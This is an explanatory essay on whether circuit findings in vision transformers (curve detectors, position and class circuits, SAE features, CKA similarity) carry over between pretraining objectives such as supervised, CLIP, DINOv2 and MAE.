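# Do circuit findings in vision transformers carry over between pretraining objectives and model families?

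## Vision transformers, their training objectives, and three meanings of "carrying over"

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and updates all the vectors together through a stack of layers. ViTs classify photographs, power image search, and encode images for chatbots that accept pictures. Mechanistic interpretability studies which internal parts of such networks produce a given behaviour, and how. Researchers usually study one or a few pretrained models. But people train ViTs on very different tasks, and a finding from a model trained to name objects may not hold for one trained to match images to captions or to fill in hidden patches.

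### One image through ViT-B/16

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer by applying the transformer, an architecture built for text, to images with as few changes as possible. ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size with patches 16 pixels wide.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields a grid of 14 by 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 by 16 pixels in three colours, which makes 768 numbers, and a learned linear map turns these into a vector that also has 768 entries. The model adds a learned position vector to each patch vector, because the patch vectors don't encode where in the image they came from. It also places one extra vector, the class token (CLS), at the front of the sequence, which brings the total to 197 tokens. The class token belongs to no patch and starts out the same for every image.

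These tokens pass through 12 layers, each with two steps. In the attention step, 12 heads work side by side. Each head computes, for every token, how much weight to give each of the 197 tokens, and writes back a weighted mixture of information from them. In the second step a small two-layer network, the MLP, processes each token separately, so information moves between positions only through attention. For a token's vector z, one layer does this:

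z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z_next = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector before a step uses it. Both steps add to the vector, and interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Apart from a last rescaling, the final class token is its starting vector plus what 144 heads and 12 MLPs added to it, so a researcher can ask how much each contributed.

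Tracing the route of that information is harder. Joseph points out in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* that every token in a ViT can attend to every other, whereas a token in a typical language model can attend only to earlier ones. For this reason, some techniques from language models don't work in ViTs.

### What each pretraining objective rewards

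In supervised training, the model outputs one score (a logit) for each class on a fixed list, and training raises the score of the correct class. ImageNet, the usual dataset, has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. This objective favors any information that helps separate the classes, so it favors encoding where a dog is standing, for example, only if that helps.

CLIP learns from captions instead of a fixed list of classes. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a separate text encoder together on 400 million image–text pairs. A batch of N pairs has N² possible pairings, and the objective raises the similarity of the N true ones while lowering that of the rest. Each batch held 32,768 pairs. The trained model has no built-in class list, so a user supplies class names, the text encoder turns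 them into vectors, and the model picks the class whose vector is closest to the image's.

SigLIP is a near relative. In CLIP's loss the captions in a batch compete with one another for each image, and the images for each caption. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, turned every pairing into its own yes-or-no question. For an image vector x and a text vector y, both scaled to length one, the loss is

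log(1 + exp(−s(t x·y + b)))

where s is +1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, and the model learns the scale t and the offset b. The offset starts at −10, since almost all pairings in a batch are false. Zhai and colleagues found that SigLIP did better with small batches and that the gap shrank as batches grew. The two objectives ask for nearly the same thing, which makes CLIP and SigLIP a mild test of whether a finding survives a change of objective.

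DINO uses neither labels nor text. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) ran two copies of one network, a "student" and a "teacher", on different crops of the same image. The teacher receives only two large crops, while the student also receives several small ones, and training pushes the student's output for one crop towards the teacher's output for another. Only the student learns by gradient descent, and the teacher's weights are a slow moving average of the student's. Centring and sharpening the teacher's output prevents the two networks from giving the same output for every image. The objective thus rewards similar outputs for a whole scene and a part of it.

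Caron and colleagues also noticed that the class token's attention in the last layer traces the outlines of objects more clearly in DINO models than in supervised ViTs. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports that, when used as a segmentation mask, the attention map overlaps the true object regions by 45.9 per cent for a DINO model and 27.3 per cent for a supervised one. The training objective therefore affects a ViT's internals, but attention maps are very different from circuits, so a difference in attention maps doesn't settle much about whether the circuits differ.

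DINOv2 keeps this loss on the class token and adds one on the patches. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) hid some patches from the student and trained it to match the teacher's output at those positions. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 142 million curated images, then distilled it into the smaller DINOv2 models by training them to reproduce its outputs. With any two sizes of DINOv2, therefore, either one was distilled from the other or both were distilled from the same model. Finding the same feature in both is weaker evidence of a general pattern than finding it in two models trained separately.

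Masked autoencoding (MAE) trains a model to reconstruct missing pixels. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed 75 per cent of the patches at random, which in the example above leaves 49 of 196 for the encoder. A small decoder then predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches alone and doesn't use category labels. With the larger ViT-L, a linear classifier on the frozen encoder reached 73.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.9 per cent when they fine-tuned the whole network on labels. The frozen encoder's output contains information about categories, but a linear classifier recovers only part of it.

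What the researcher has at the end differs a good deal:

| Pretraining | Output of the released model | Class labels | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | One score per class | Yes | No |
| CLIP, SigLIP | An image vector comparable with text vectors | Only through written class names | Yes |
| DINO, DINOv2 | Vectors for the image and its patches | No | No |
| MAE | Token vectors; users discard the decoder | No | No |

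A circuit explains some output. For DINO or MAE, a researcher must first choose an output or build one, for instance by training a linear classifier on top of the model, and the classifier is then part of what the circuit explains.

### Families and current models

All of these objectives can train a plain ViT, which keeps the number of tokens and their width constant from the first layer to the last. Hierarchical designs such as the Swin Transformer and the Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT) instead reduce the number of tokens as depth increases. Swin does this by merging neighbouring tokens between stages, and it computes attention inside small windows. Neither model has a single residual stream of fixed width running through the whole network.

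DINOv3 is a newer plain ViT that succeeds DINOv2. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a 6.7-billion-parameter teacher and distilled it into smaller ViTs and convolutional networks. They changed the patch size from 14 to 16 pixels, replaced learned position vectors with rotary ones, and built a new dataset of 1.7 billion images. They also added a loss, Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patch representations close to those in an earlier checkpoint of the same model. Without it, classification kept improving in long training runs, but segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps because patch representations came to resemble those of unrelated patches elsewhere in the image. If a circuit found in DINOv2 were missing from DINOv3, any of these changes could be the cause.

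*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) combined the sigmoid loss with a captioning loss from the start, and added DINO-style self-distillation and masked prediction for the last 20 per cent of training. A model classed as "image–text" has therefore also had some of DINO's training. The model forms its image vector by attention pooling over the patches. A 256-pixel image gives 256 patches and 256 tokens, so there is no class token for a researcher to intervene on.

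*A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares the encoders people now choose from by pairing 70 encoder configurations with three language models. It groups 43 of the 70 as learning from language, 11 from images alone and 7 from reconstruction. The rest are distilled models and encoders that produce discrete codes. SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP, a family that follows CLIP's recipe, consistently ranked highest. The list has no Swin or PVT, but it includes newer encoders, such as the small ones from *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026). Those were trained on the DINOv3 dataset, so families with different names can share training images.

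### Features, circuits and how to test them

A feature is a direction or sparse unit in a model's activations that responds to one recognisable thing, such as black and white stripes. A circuit is a subset of the model's parts and connections that accounts for one behaviour. A circuit for recognising tabby cats might consist of an early head that detects pointed edges, an MLP that combines them into an ear feature, and a late head that carries the result to the class token.

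Activation patching tests whether part of a model affects its output by replacing one internal activation with its value from another input. In a supervised ViT, Joseph replaced the output of a single head at the class token, and the prediction changed from tabby cat to Border collie. The head had been gathering information from patches with the cat's ears and face. Joseph leaves open whether it does the same on other images.

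Heads and neurons are often poor units for such tests, because a network represents more features than it has neurons and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to pull these apart. It is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a long list f of mostly zero values and then rebuilds x from the list:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ ≈ W₂f + b₂

Training penalises both the error between x and x̂ and the amount of activity in f. For a patch on a zebra's flank, one active unit might stand for stripes and another for short hair. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, released SAEs that expand the 768 numbers of a base-size ViT into 49,152 units. In one CLIP model, more than 500 units were active per patch, against 12 to 74 per token in SAEs for the language model GPT-2 Small. When they capped the number at 64 or 128, some units still responded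 to several things, so vision SAEs only partly achieve the aim of having each unit represent one thing.

Once a researcher has a candidate circuit, two scores measure how good it is. Let m be a number that captures the behaviour, say the logit for "tabby cat" minus the logit for "Border collie". Write G for the whole model, C for the model with only the circuit left working, and ∅ for the model with every part switched off, which usually means overwriting each part with its average value over many images. Faithfulness is

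(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Suppose the preference for "tabby cat" is 6 in the whole model, 1 in the switched-off model and 5 in the circuit alone. Faithfulness is then (5 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 0.8, so the circuit keeps 80 per cent of the preference above the switched-off baseline. Completeness applies the same formula to the model with only the circuit removed, and lower scores are better. If the preference there is 1.5, the score is 0.1. A score of 0.7 would mean that the model has another route to "tabby cat" outside the circuit.

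A faithfulness score means little without the size of the circuit, because the whole model trivially has a faithfulness of 1. The result can also depend on the choice of replacement value.

### Three claims

A circuit finding can carry over to a second model in three senses. The method carries over if the same procedure also finds faithful circuits in the second model. The parts carry over if the second model contains the same features, or attention heads with the same function. The universality hypothesis extends this claim to networks in general. The algorithm carries over if the second model computes the same sequence of intermediate results.

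The method claim does not establish the algorithm claim, as work on icons shows. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied how CLIP and DINO encoders recognise abstract concepts in icons. It used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce what an MLP computes. For purely pictorial icons, colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers, and object-like features came before the abstract concept. For icons with rendered text, such as one for "news" that shows the word NEWS next to a microphone and a globe, the progression was instead from visual primitives to text.

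Two models might both label this icon "news", one from the printed word and the other from the microphone and globe. A transcoder could produce a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.9 in each. The method would then have carried over, but not the algorithm. The parts might also have carried over, if both models have a feature for the word and a feature for microphones but each uses a different one to produce the label. Faithfulness can't show whether the algorithm or the parts carried over, because it only compares a circuit with its own model.

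Two training runs that start from different random weights may also produce models that carry out the same algorithm in different places. The fourth head of a layer in one model need not do the same thing as the fourth head of that layer in the other, so a researcher who looks only at the same head in both models would miss the shared algorithm.

Much of the practical interest is in saving work. Prisma gives access to more than 75 vision and video models through one interface, so running a method on a new model is fairly easy. Interpreting the results is harder, because one SAE of Prisma's size for each of 12 layers comes to about 590,000 units in a single base-size model. If the parts carried over, auditors could reuse much of the labelling instead of starting again with every new encoder.

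Whether circuits carry over also matters for safety. Ding and colleagues propose using their circuits to check that a model relies on the visual cues its users intend, and to intervene when it relies on spurious ones. They mention misleading icons as a possible attack on AI agents that share an interface with people. An auditor might find and disable the route by which printed words mislead one encoder. If the developer later switches to an encoder that processes the same icons by another route, the fix may no longer work.

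## Curve detectors and feature circuits in three vision transformers

The universality hypothesis, which holds that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks, predates circuit research on vision transformers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) speculatively proposed it for convolutional networks, an earlier type of vision model that slides small learned filters across an image. Their main example was the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved lines at one orientation. Five years later, researchers at Yonsei University found curve detectors in a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, with similar-looking circuits feeding them.

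### Curve detectors in convolutional networks

Most of the early work was on InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies ImageNet photographs. In one of its early layers, ten neurons respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover most of the full range of orientations.

A neuron that fires for pictures of curves may be responding to something that often appears with them. For example, many of the images that most strongly activate one of the ten neurons show clocks. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) checked for this with attribution, which measures how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to an activation. They visualized the results and found that the neuron was responding to the curves in the images.

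They used tuning curves to test whether the ten neurons detect rotated versions of the same feature. They took images that excite one neuron, rotated them in steps, and recorded the activations of all ten neurons at each angle. Each neuron's activation peaked around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, the next one started.

They also drew artificial curves of varying orientation and radius. Some drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on real images. The neurons responded less to sharp corners, and their response grew as the corners became rounder. A radial tuning curve plots these responses for a whole family of neurons. The direction from the centre of the plot gives the orientation of the drawn curve, and the distance from the centre gives the activation.

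The ten neurons don't cover every curve orientation. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used SAEs to find features that respond to curves at the missing orientations. A researcher who compares two models neuron by neuron could therefore wrongly conclude that one lacks a feature that is spread over several of its neurons.

InceptionV1's weights also show how it detects curves. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces line detectors back to colour contrast detectors. A horizontal line detector receives positive weights from horizontal contrast detectors and negative weights from vertical ones. Line detectors and small early curve detectors then feed into larger curve detectors. The weights from an early curve detector to a late one form a 5×5 grid, with the positive weights along an arc. The late detector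 fires when short curves appear along this arc, each tangent to it, and early detectors for the opposite orientation suppress it.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then built an artificial network by hand on the same principles. Its neurons responded to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's do, across a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that the researchers had understood the algorithm.

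The evidence from other models was much thinner. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues showed curve detectors from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 next to those from InceptionV1, and reported seeing some low-level features again in models trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes. They called this evidence anecdotal. For a proper test, they wrote, researchers would have to characterise several features and show that those features, and not merely correlated ones, form in many models. Detectors of fur texture and dog bodies, for instance, fire on many of the same images but are different features. Researchers would then have to find the same weights between matching features in each model. Cammarata and colleagues planned a third article on curve detectors that would compare models, but Distill, the journal that published the series, doesn't list one.

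### How the residual replacement model builds a circuit

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, extended this programme to vision transformers. They studied three base-size models, each trained with a different objective: a supervised ViT-B/16, CLIP ViT-B/16, and DINOv2 ViT-B/14. Their DINOv2 has registers, which are extra blank tokens that the model can use to store global information.

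For every layer they studied, they trained an SAE on the residual stream, using ImageNet images for all three models. They used TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest entries of the feature list and set the rest to zero. They accepted an SAE only if it explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in the activations. Deeper layers, except the last two, generally needed more features or a larger k to reach this threshold.

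The replacement model is a graph whose nodes are these features, with edges between features in neighbouring layers. Each layer also has an error node for whatever the SAE does not reconstruct. Attention heads and MLPs have no nodes of their own and matter only through how they shape the effect of one layer's features on the next layer's.

Kim and colleagues labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 across the three models. In the supervised ViT, one feature in the earliest layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the whole corner falls inside one patch. A feature in layer 5 responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animal. The researchers and 16 students from outside the field also rated how easy features and neurons were to interpret, without knowing which was which. Both groups rated features higher at every layer, although the middle layers were harder to interpret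 than the early and late ones.

The labels fall into categories such as line, colour, texture, object and position. In all three models, colours and lines are common early on and objects later. This similarity is loose, because the proportions could match even if "object" features responded to dogs' noses in one model and signboards in another.

The next step is to find out which features affect each other. Activation patching would require a separate run of the model for every replacement, which is far too slow for thousands of features per layer. Attribution patching estimates the result from gradients instead. For an upstream feature u and a downstream feature d, the importance of the edge is

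I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

where u′ is the median activation of u over the dataset and m is the logit of the target class minus the average logit over all classes. Suppose a stripe feature has an activation of 5 and a median of 1. If one more unit of it adds 0.5 to a tabby feature, and one more unit of the tabby feature adds 0.2 to m, the edge has an importance of 0.2 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.4. Returning the stripe feature to its usual level would then lower m by about 0.4 through this edge. The estimate treats every response as a straight line, so it can go wrong when a response levels off.

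Kim and colleagues select the circuit backwards, starting in the final layer with the k features that matter most for the target class. In each earlier layer in turn, they add up the importance of each feature's edges to the features already chosen and keep the top k. Previous methods for language models ranked a feature by its edges to all downstream features, including those that the circuit leaves out.

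The number of tokens is a further problem. With 197 tokens, a single pair of features has 197², or 38,809, token-to-token connections. Kim and colleagues therefore treat each feature as one node and average its activation over all tokens. They need only the summed importance of an edge, which they can rearrange as

Σᵢ Σⱼ (∂m/∂dⱼ)(∂dⱼ/∂uᵢ)(uᵢ − uᵢ′) = Σᵢ ∂/∂uᵢ [Σⱼ (∂m/∂dⱼ) dⱼ] (uᵢ − uᵢ′)

with i and j running over the tokens and ∂m/∂dⱼ held constant inside the brackets. One backward pass per downstream feature then covers all tokens at once. This makes the calculation about 200 times faster and brings it down to a few seconds per image. But it also removes location from the circuit, which can show that a green feature contributed to the label "Granny Smith" but not where in the image the green was.

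Finally, gradients in ViTs are noisy, partly because attention and layer normalisation disturb them on the way back through the network. Kim and colleagues adapted a correction called LibraGrad, which prunes or rescales some of the backward paths. After the correction, the contributions of the inputs a and the bias terms b add up exactly to the output:

m = (∂m/∂a) · a + (∂m/∂b) · b

To keep this property for SAE features, they also blocked the gradient through the step where the SAE divides its input by the standard deviation. The correction changes the importance scores, and so which features end up in the circuit, but not what the model computes.

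### How much of the difference between models comes from the tool

Kim and colleagues tested the circuits on 1,500 images from the ImageNet validation set. The table gives faithfulness in per cent, with the gap between the supervised ViT and CLIP in the last column.

| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP | ViT minus CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, random | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 | 3.2 |
| Features, ranked by all downstream edges | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 | 14.2 |
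| Features, ranked by edges to the circuit | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 | 22.0 |
| The same, with gradient correction | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 | 11.8 |
| Neurons, ranked by edges to the circuit | 26.3 | 26.7 | 30.2 | −3.9 |
| The same, with gradient correction | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 | 29.0 |

The full method reaches 94.1, 85.1 and 82.3 per cent, far above the random circuits, so it carries over to all three models. Each score is an area under a curve that combines circuits of 11 sizes, from no features to as many per layer as the largest SAE has. The circuits in the paper's diagrams keep only three features per layer, so 94.1 per cent is not their faithfulness.

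The gap between the models is harder to interpret because it depends on gradient correction. The supervised ViT leads CLIP by 22.0 points without the correction and by 11.8 with it. The models, SAEs and images are the same in both cases, so about 10 points of the uncorrected gap came from how the method estimated importance. The gap between DINOv2 and CLIP shrinks proportionally more, from 11.9 points to 2.8. The uncorrected results would therefore overstate the case that CLIP reaches its decisions in a more diffuse way that a sparse circuit can't capture.

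Some of this shrinkage may come from the scale's ceiling of 100, since the supervised ViT had only 25.8 points left to gain, while CLIP had 47.8. CLIP's unexplained share was 1.9 times the ViT's before the correction and is 3.0 times the ViT's after it. For neurons, CLIP leads by 3.9 points before the correction and the ViT leads by 29.0 after it, which suggests that better gradients do not simply bring the models together. The choice of unit and gradient can therefore reverse the ranking of the models, and it may also affect the remaining 11.8-point gap.

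Other choices matter less. When Kim and colleagues tried two other rules for how many features to keep per layer, the faithfulness scores changed by less than one point. They also reimplemented Cross-Layer Attribution, a method designed for convolutional networks, which reached 56.3 per cent for the ViT, 41.3 for DINOv2 and 36.7 for CLIP. The models ranked in the same order in both tests.

The score depends on a class logit, which only the supervised ViT has built in, so the 11.8 points could also partly reflect whatever supplies the logit in CLIP.

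Kim and colleagues also report completeness as 100 minus the score, so that higher is better. Their circuits reach at least 99.6 per cent in all three models. But random circuits reach 78.1 per cent in the ViT, 90.1 in DINOv2 and 84.4 in CLIP, so this measure doesn't separate good circuits from bad ones very well.

The third measure, causality, tests the connections inside the circuit by switching off its features in one layer and recording how far the activations of its later features fall, as a share of their original values. The average drop is 54.5 per cent in the ViT, 54.8 in DINOv2 and 53.8 in CLIP, compared with 31 to 36 per cent for random circuits. Causality alone would therefore show almost no difference between the pretraining objectives.

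### Curve and position circuits

To test for curve detectors in the supervised ViT, Kim and colleagues made images with one drawn curve in every patch. They recorded each feature's highest activation at each angle and plotted these as radial tuning curves. Each curve feature in the second layer responded to a particular angle, and together the features covered the full range of angles.

They then asked which earlier features drive a given curve detector. The only change to the method is that m becomes the activation of the chosen feature instead of a class logit. For a layer-3 feature that responds to the upper half of a curve, the circuit begins with colour-contrast features in layer 0. These combine into a line detector in layer 1, lines combine into a curve detector in layer 2, and curves and lines together produce the layer-3 feature. Kim and colleagues found the same kind of progression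 in DINOv2 and CLIP, where lines at different angles combine into curve detectors by layer 3. They describe the ViT's circuit as mechanistically similar to the one in InceptionV1.

The ViT results support a shared order of features, from contrast to lines to curves, but leave open whether the networks combine them in the same way. The evidence is weaker than in InceptionV1, whose weights showed where each short curve had to lie and which orientations suppressed the neuron. The ViT circuit is averaged over tokens, so it can't show whether the lines that feed a curve detector lie along the curve or elsewhere in the image. The ViT test also used drawn curves small enough to fit in a patch 16 pixels wide, while the InceptionV1 neurons prefer a radius of about 60 pixels.

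Position detectors respond to a place in the image whatever is shown there. Kim and colleagues identified them by the mutual information between a feature's activity and the position of the patch:

I = (1/T) Σₚ [rₚ log(rₚ/r) + (1 − rₚ) log((1 − rₚ)/(1 − r))]

Here rₚ is how often the feature is active at position p, r is how often it is active overall, and T is the number of patches. A feature that is equally active everywhere scores zero. The researchers counted any feature scoring above 0.05 as a position detector. In the supervised ViT, position detectors in early layers tend to pick out single rows, columns or patches, while those in deeper layers cover broader areas. Together, the detectors cover the whole image.

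The position circuits also look alike across the models, in that narrow position features combine into more complex ones, but the resulting features differ. The example from the supervised ViT responds to the left side of an object. DINOv2's responds to background at the top and bottom of the image, and CLIP's, which is built from a bottom-position feature and an object feature, responds to background at the bottom. Part of the input to the supervised ViT's feature comes from an error node in layer 2, so the SAE has missed some of what the feature depends on.

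Position features are also weak evidence that a finding carries over between pretraining objectives. All three models add a learned position vector to every patch at the input, so each has position information in its residual stream regardless of what else it learns. DINOv3 would be a harder test because it uses rotary position embeddings instead.

### Class circuits and similarity across images

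Circuits for whole classes run from simple properties to specific objects. When the supervised ViT labels a photograph "Granny Smith", features for green dominate layers 0 to 5. A feature for round shapes appears in layer 6, one for round fruit in layer 8, and one that responds only to Granny Smith apples in layer 9. Some features carry over almost unchanged from one layer to the next, while others combine. Two layer-3 features have cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with a feature in layer 4, and their combination has a similarity of 0.62, which suggests that the model builds the later feature from both.

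The example circuits from the other models progress similarly. In DINOv2, the circuit for "hare" begins with textures and shapes, then includes an animal-eye feature in layer 4, and ends with the hare's face and whiskers. The circuit for "goose" includes the same animal-eye feature. In CLIP, the circuit for "wall clock" begins with the background, then includes numbers and tick marks, and ends with round clocks followed by clocks in general.

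Kim and colleagues didn't draw circuits for the same class in any two models, so these examples can't separate the effect of the pretraining objective from the effect of the class. Three of the four CLIP circuits begin with the background of the object, while the Granny Smith circuit in the ViT doesn't, but a wall clock on a bare wall may have a more useful background than an apple. Circuits for the same photographs in all three models would show whether CLIP relies on backgrounds more.

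Kim and colleagues compare circuits numerically only between images processed by the same model, not between models. For each pair of images, they take each image's top 100 features in each layer, measure the overlap with the Dice score, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), and subtract the overlap expected from random sets of features. If the images share 40 of their top 100 features, the score before subtraction is 0.4. In all three models, the overlap rises in later layers for images of the same class and stays low for images of different classes.

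The rising trend means that each model processes two tabby cats more similarly in its deeper layers. It doesn't show that the supervised ViT and CLIP process a tabby cat in the same way, because the models could have completely different late features and still produce the same trend. Any model that separates the classes well would probably show a similar trend, because its last layers have to represent images of the same class similarly.

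So far, the circuits have been put to practical use in only one model, the supervised ViT. ImageNet photographs of freight cars often include graffiti, and this model's circuit for "freight car" contains a graffiti feature in layer 9. Kim and colleagues switched off one such misleading feature for each of seven classes and measured how well the model separates images of the real object from images that contain only the misleading cue. The average score (an area under the curve, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy on ImageNet went from 0.849 to 0.848. A method that analyses the whole training set of each class reached an average score of 0.917.

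This result is useful because finding the feature took only one image per class. But the edit removes feature 2371 from a dictionary that belongs to one layer of one model. CLIP's dictionary has its own numbering and may contain no single feature for graffiti. Someone who wanted the same fix in CLIP would still have to do the work that universality is supposed to save: build the circuit again, find the feature by hand and repeat the test.

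### Other explanations for the match

Edges and curves may be the least useful features for distinguishing one training objective from another. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, call curve detectors a natural feature for a vision system to have, and note that biologists had already found them in animals' visual cortex. First-layer units in convolutional networks often prefer particular orientations, as neurons in the primary visual cortex do, according to *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*. Transformers with unusual training were also sensitive to oriented edges in their early layers in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026), while untrained models had no such structure.

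If nearly every trained vision system develops edge and curve detectors, it isn't surprising that CLIP and DINOv2 do too. The finding fits the universality hypothesis for early layers but provides little evidence about late layers, where a model trained on captions is more likely to differ from one trained on labels.

An untrained network is a useful control for claims of this kind. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) reports how well a linear classifier can detect object boundaries from a ViT's activations. The classifier's average precision peaked at 0.833 in layer 5 of the pretrained model, but was about 0.60 at every layer with random weights, so only the difference of 0.23 reflects learning. Kim and colleagues compare their circuits with random selections of features, but not with circuits from an untrained ViT. That comparison would show how often SAEs and human labellers find "line" and "curve"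 features in a network without any training.

The match between the models also rests on human judgement. People named each feature after looking at the patches that activate it most strongly, then compared the resulting diagrams. Kim and colleagues cross-checked their labels but acknowledge that the process is still subjective. There is no score for how similar a curve circuit in CLIP is to one in DINOv2, and such a score is hard to define because the SAEs were trained separately. Training dictionaries jointly on several models can avoid this problem. By the standard that Olah and colleagues set in *Zoom In*, the study characterises features in several models but doesn't show that the connections between those features have the same structure across models.

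Those connections run through attention, which the replacement model bypasses. Two models could have the same residual circuits, with line features in layer 1 and curve features in layer 2, even if one gathers lines from neighbouring patches through an attention head and the other builds the curve inside each patch with its MLP. There is some reason to expect such differences. *I Walk the Line* (2026) examines attention heads that treat patches on a continuous contour differently from other patches. These heads are concentrated in layers 1 and 2 in the supervised models, extend through layers 4 and 5 in DINOv2 and MAE, and come before layer 4 in CLIP. These are roughly the layers in which Kim and colleagues found their curve circuits. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), which later compared whole circuits, also found different wiring in CLIP, DINO and a supervised ViT.

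Finally, each objective is represented by a single model. DINOv2 differs from the other two in patch size and registers as well as objective, and the three models learned from different images. The SAEs and the faithfulness tests all used ImageNet, which suits a model trained on ImageNet's labels better than one trained on web images with captions. Two supervised ViTs that started from different random weights might also differ by several points of faithfulness, and without measuring that difference, it is unclear whether a gap of 11.8 points is large.

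## Similarity scores and shared feature dictionaries

Kim and colleagues compared their circuits by eye, but other researchers have compared vision models numerically, by scoring how similarly whole layers of two models represent the same images or by training a single feature dictionary on several models.

### Comparing whole layers with CKA

Neurons, like attention heads, don't line up by position across models, and two layers may not even have the same number of neurons. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, therefore introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers relate a set of images to one another. Let X hold one layer's activations, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron, and let Y hold the other layer's activations for the same images. After subtracting each column's average,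 linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It doesn't change if someone reorders or rotates a layer's neurons, or multiplies them all by the same number.

Suppose two models have two neurons each, and both models process the same four photographs: a dog by day facing left, a dog at night facing right, a car by day facing right, and a car at night facing left. Every neuron outputs +1 or −1. In both models, the first neuron separates dogs from cars. The second separates day from night in model A and left from right in model B. The two dog–car neurons have a dot product of 4, and every other pair across the models has a dot product of 0, so the numerator is 4² = 16. XᵀX and YᵀY each have a norm of √(4² + 4²) = √32, so the denominator is √32 × √32 = 32. CKA is therefore 16/32 = 0.5, which seems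 fair for two models that share one of their two features.

But the score changes a lot if some neurons have larger outputs than others:

| Change to the example | Features in common | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| None | One of two | 0.50 |
| Both models triple the dog–car neuron | One of two | 0.99 |
| Both models have dog–car and day–night neurons, but A triples the first and B the second | Both | 0.22 |

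A high CKA score doesn't establish that two models have the same parts. In the second row, the score is almost perfect, yet only one of the models has a circuit that relies on the day–night neuron. This can happen because CKA gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more, as Kornblith and colleagues show.

A low score doesn't show that two models compute different things, either. In the last row, each model's next layer could divide its incoming weights by three, and the two models would then compute the same thing. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) includes a proof that CKA need not approach 1 even when two networks compute exactly the same function from one layer to the next.

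CKA is still useful for finding which layers correspond. Kornblith and colleagues used it to match layers between networks that started from different random weights, where earlier measures had failed. They also found that early layers, but not later ones, were similar in networks trained on different datasets.

### Which objectives produce similar layers

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021), the first large CKA study of ViTs, compared supervised ViTs with ResNets, a family of convolutional networks. The lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT's, and the rest of the ResNet resembled about the next third. The final third of the ViT was less similar to anything in the ResNet. Similar representations can therefore appear at quite different depths, and a comparison of layer 6 with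 layer 6 could miss them.

Raghu and colleagues also compared subsets of the attention heads in the ViT's first layer with the ResNet's lower layers. Heads that attend to nearby patches produced the most similar representations, and the similarity fell steadily as the subset included heads that attend further away. Unlike a convolutional network, the ViT has access to distant parts of the image from the first layer.

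To study the pretraining objective while keeping the architecture and images the same, *Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) compares three ViT-B/16 models, DINO, MoCo-v3 and MAE, all trained on ImageNet without labels. DINO and MoCo-v3 learn by joint embedding, which means that training rewards similar outputs for different views of one image.

Corresponding layers of DINO and MoCo-v3 matched closely until the final three. MAE was very different from both. The first quarter of its layers resembled the first half of the other two models, and the rest resembled their second half. Within each layer, the attention and normalisation steps differed much more than the first linear layer of the MLP. The first and middle attention layers of MoCo-v3 were not similar to any attention layer in MAE.

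This complicates the evidence for shared early features from Kim and colleagues' curve circuits. They didn't study MAE, which, judging by CKA, is the most likely to differ in early layers, and their replacement model bypasses attention, where Shekhar and colleagues found much of the difference.

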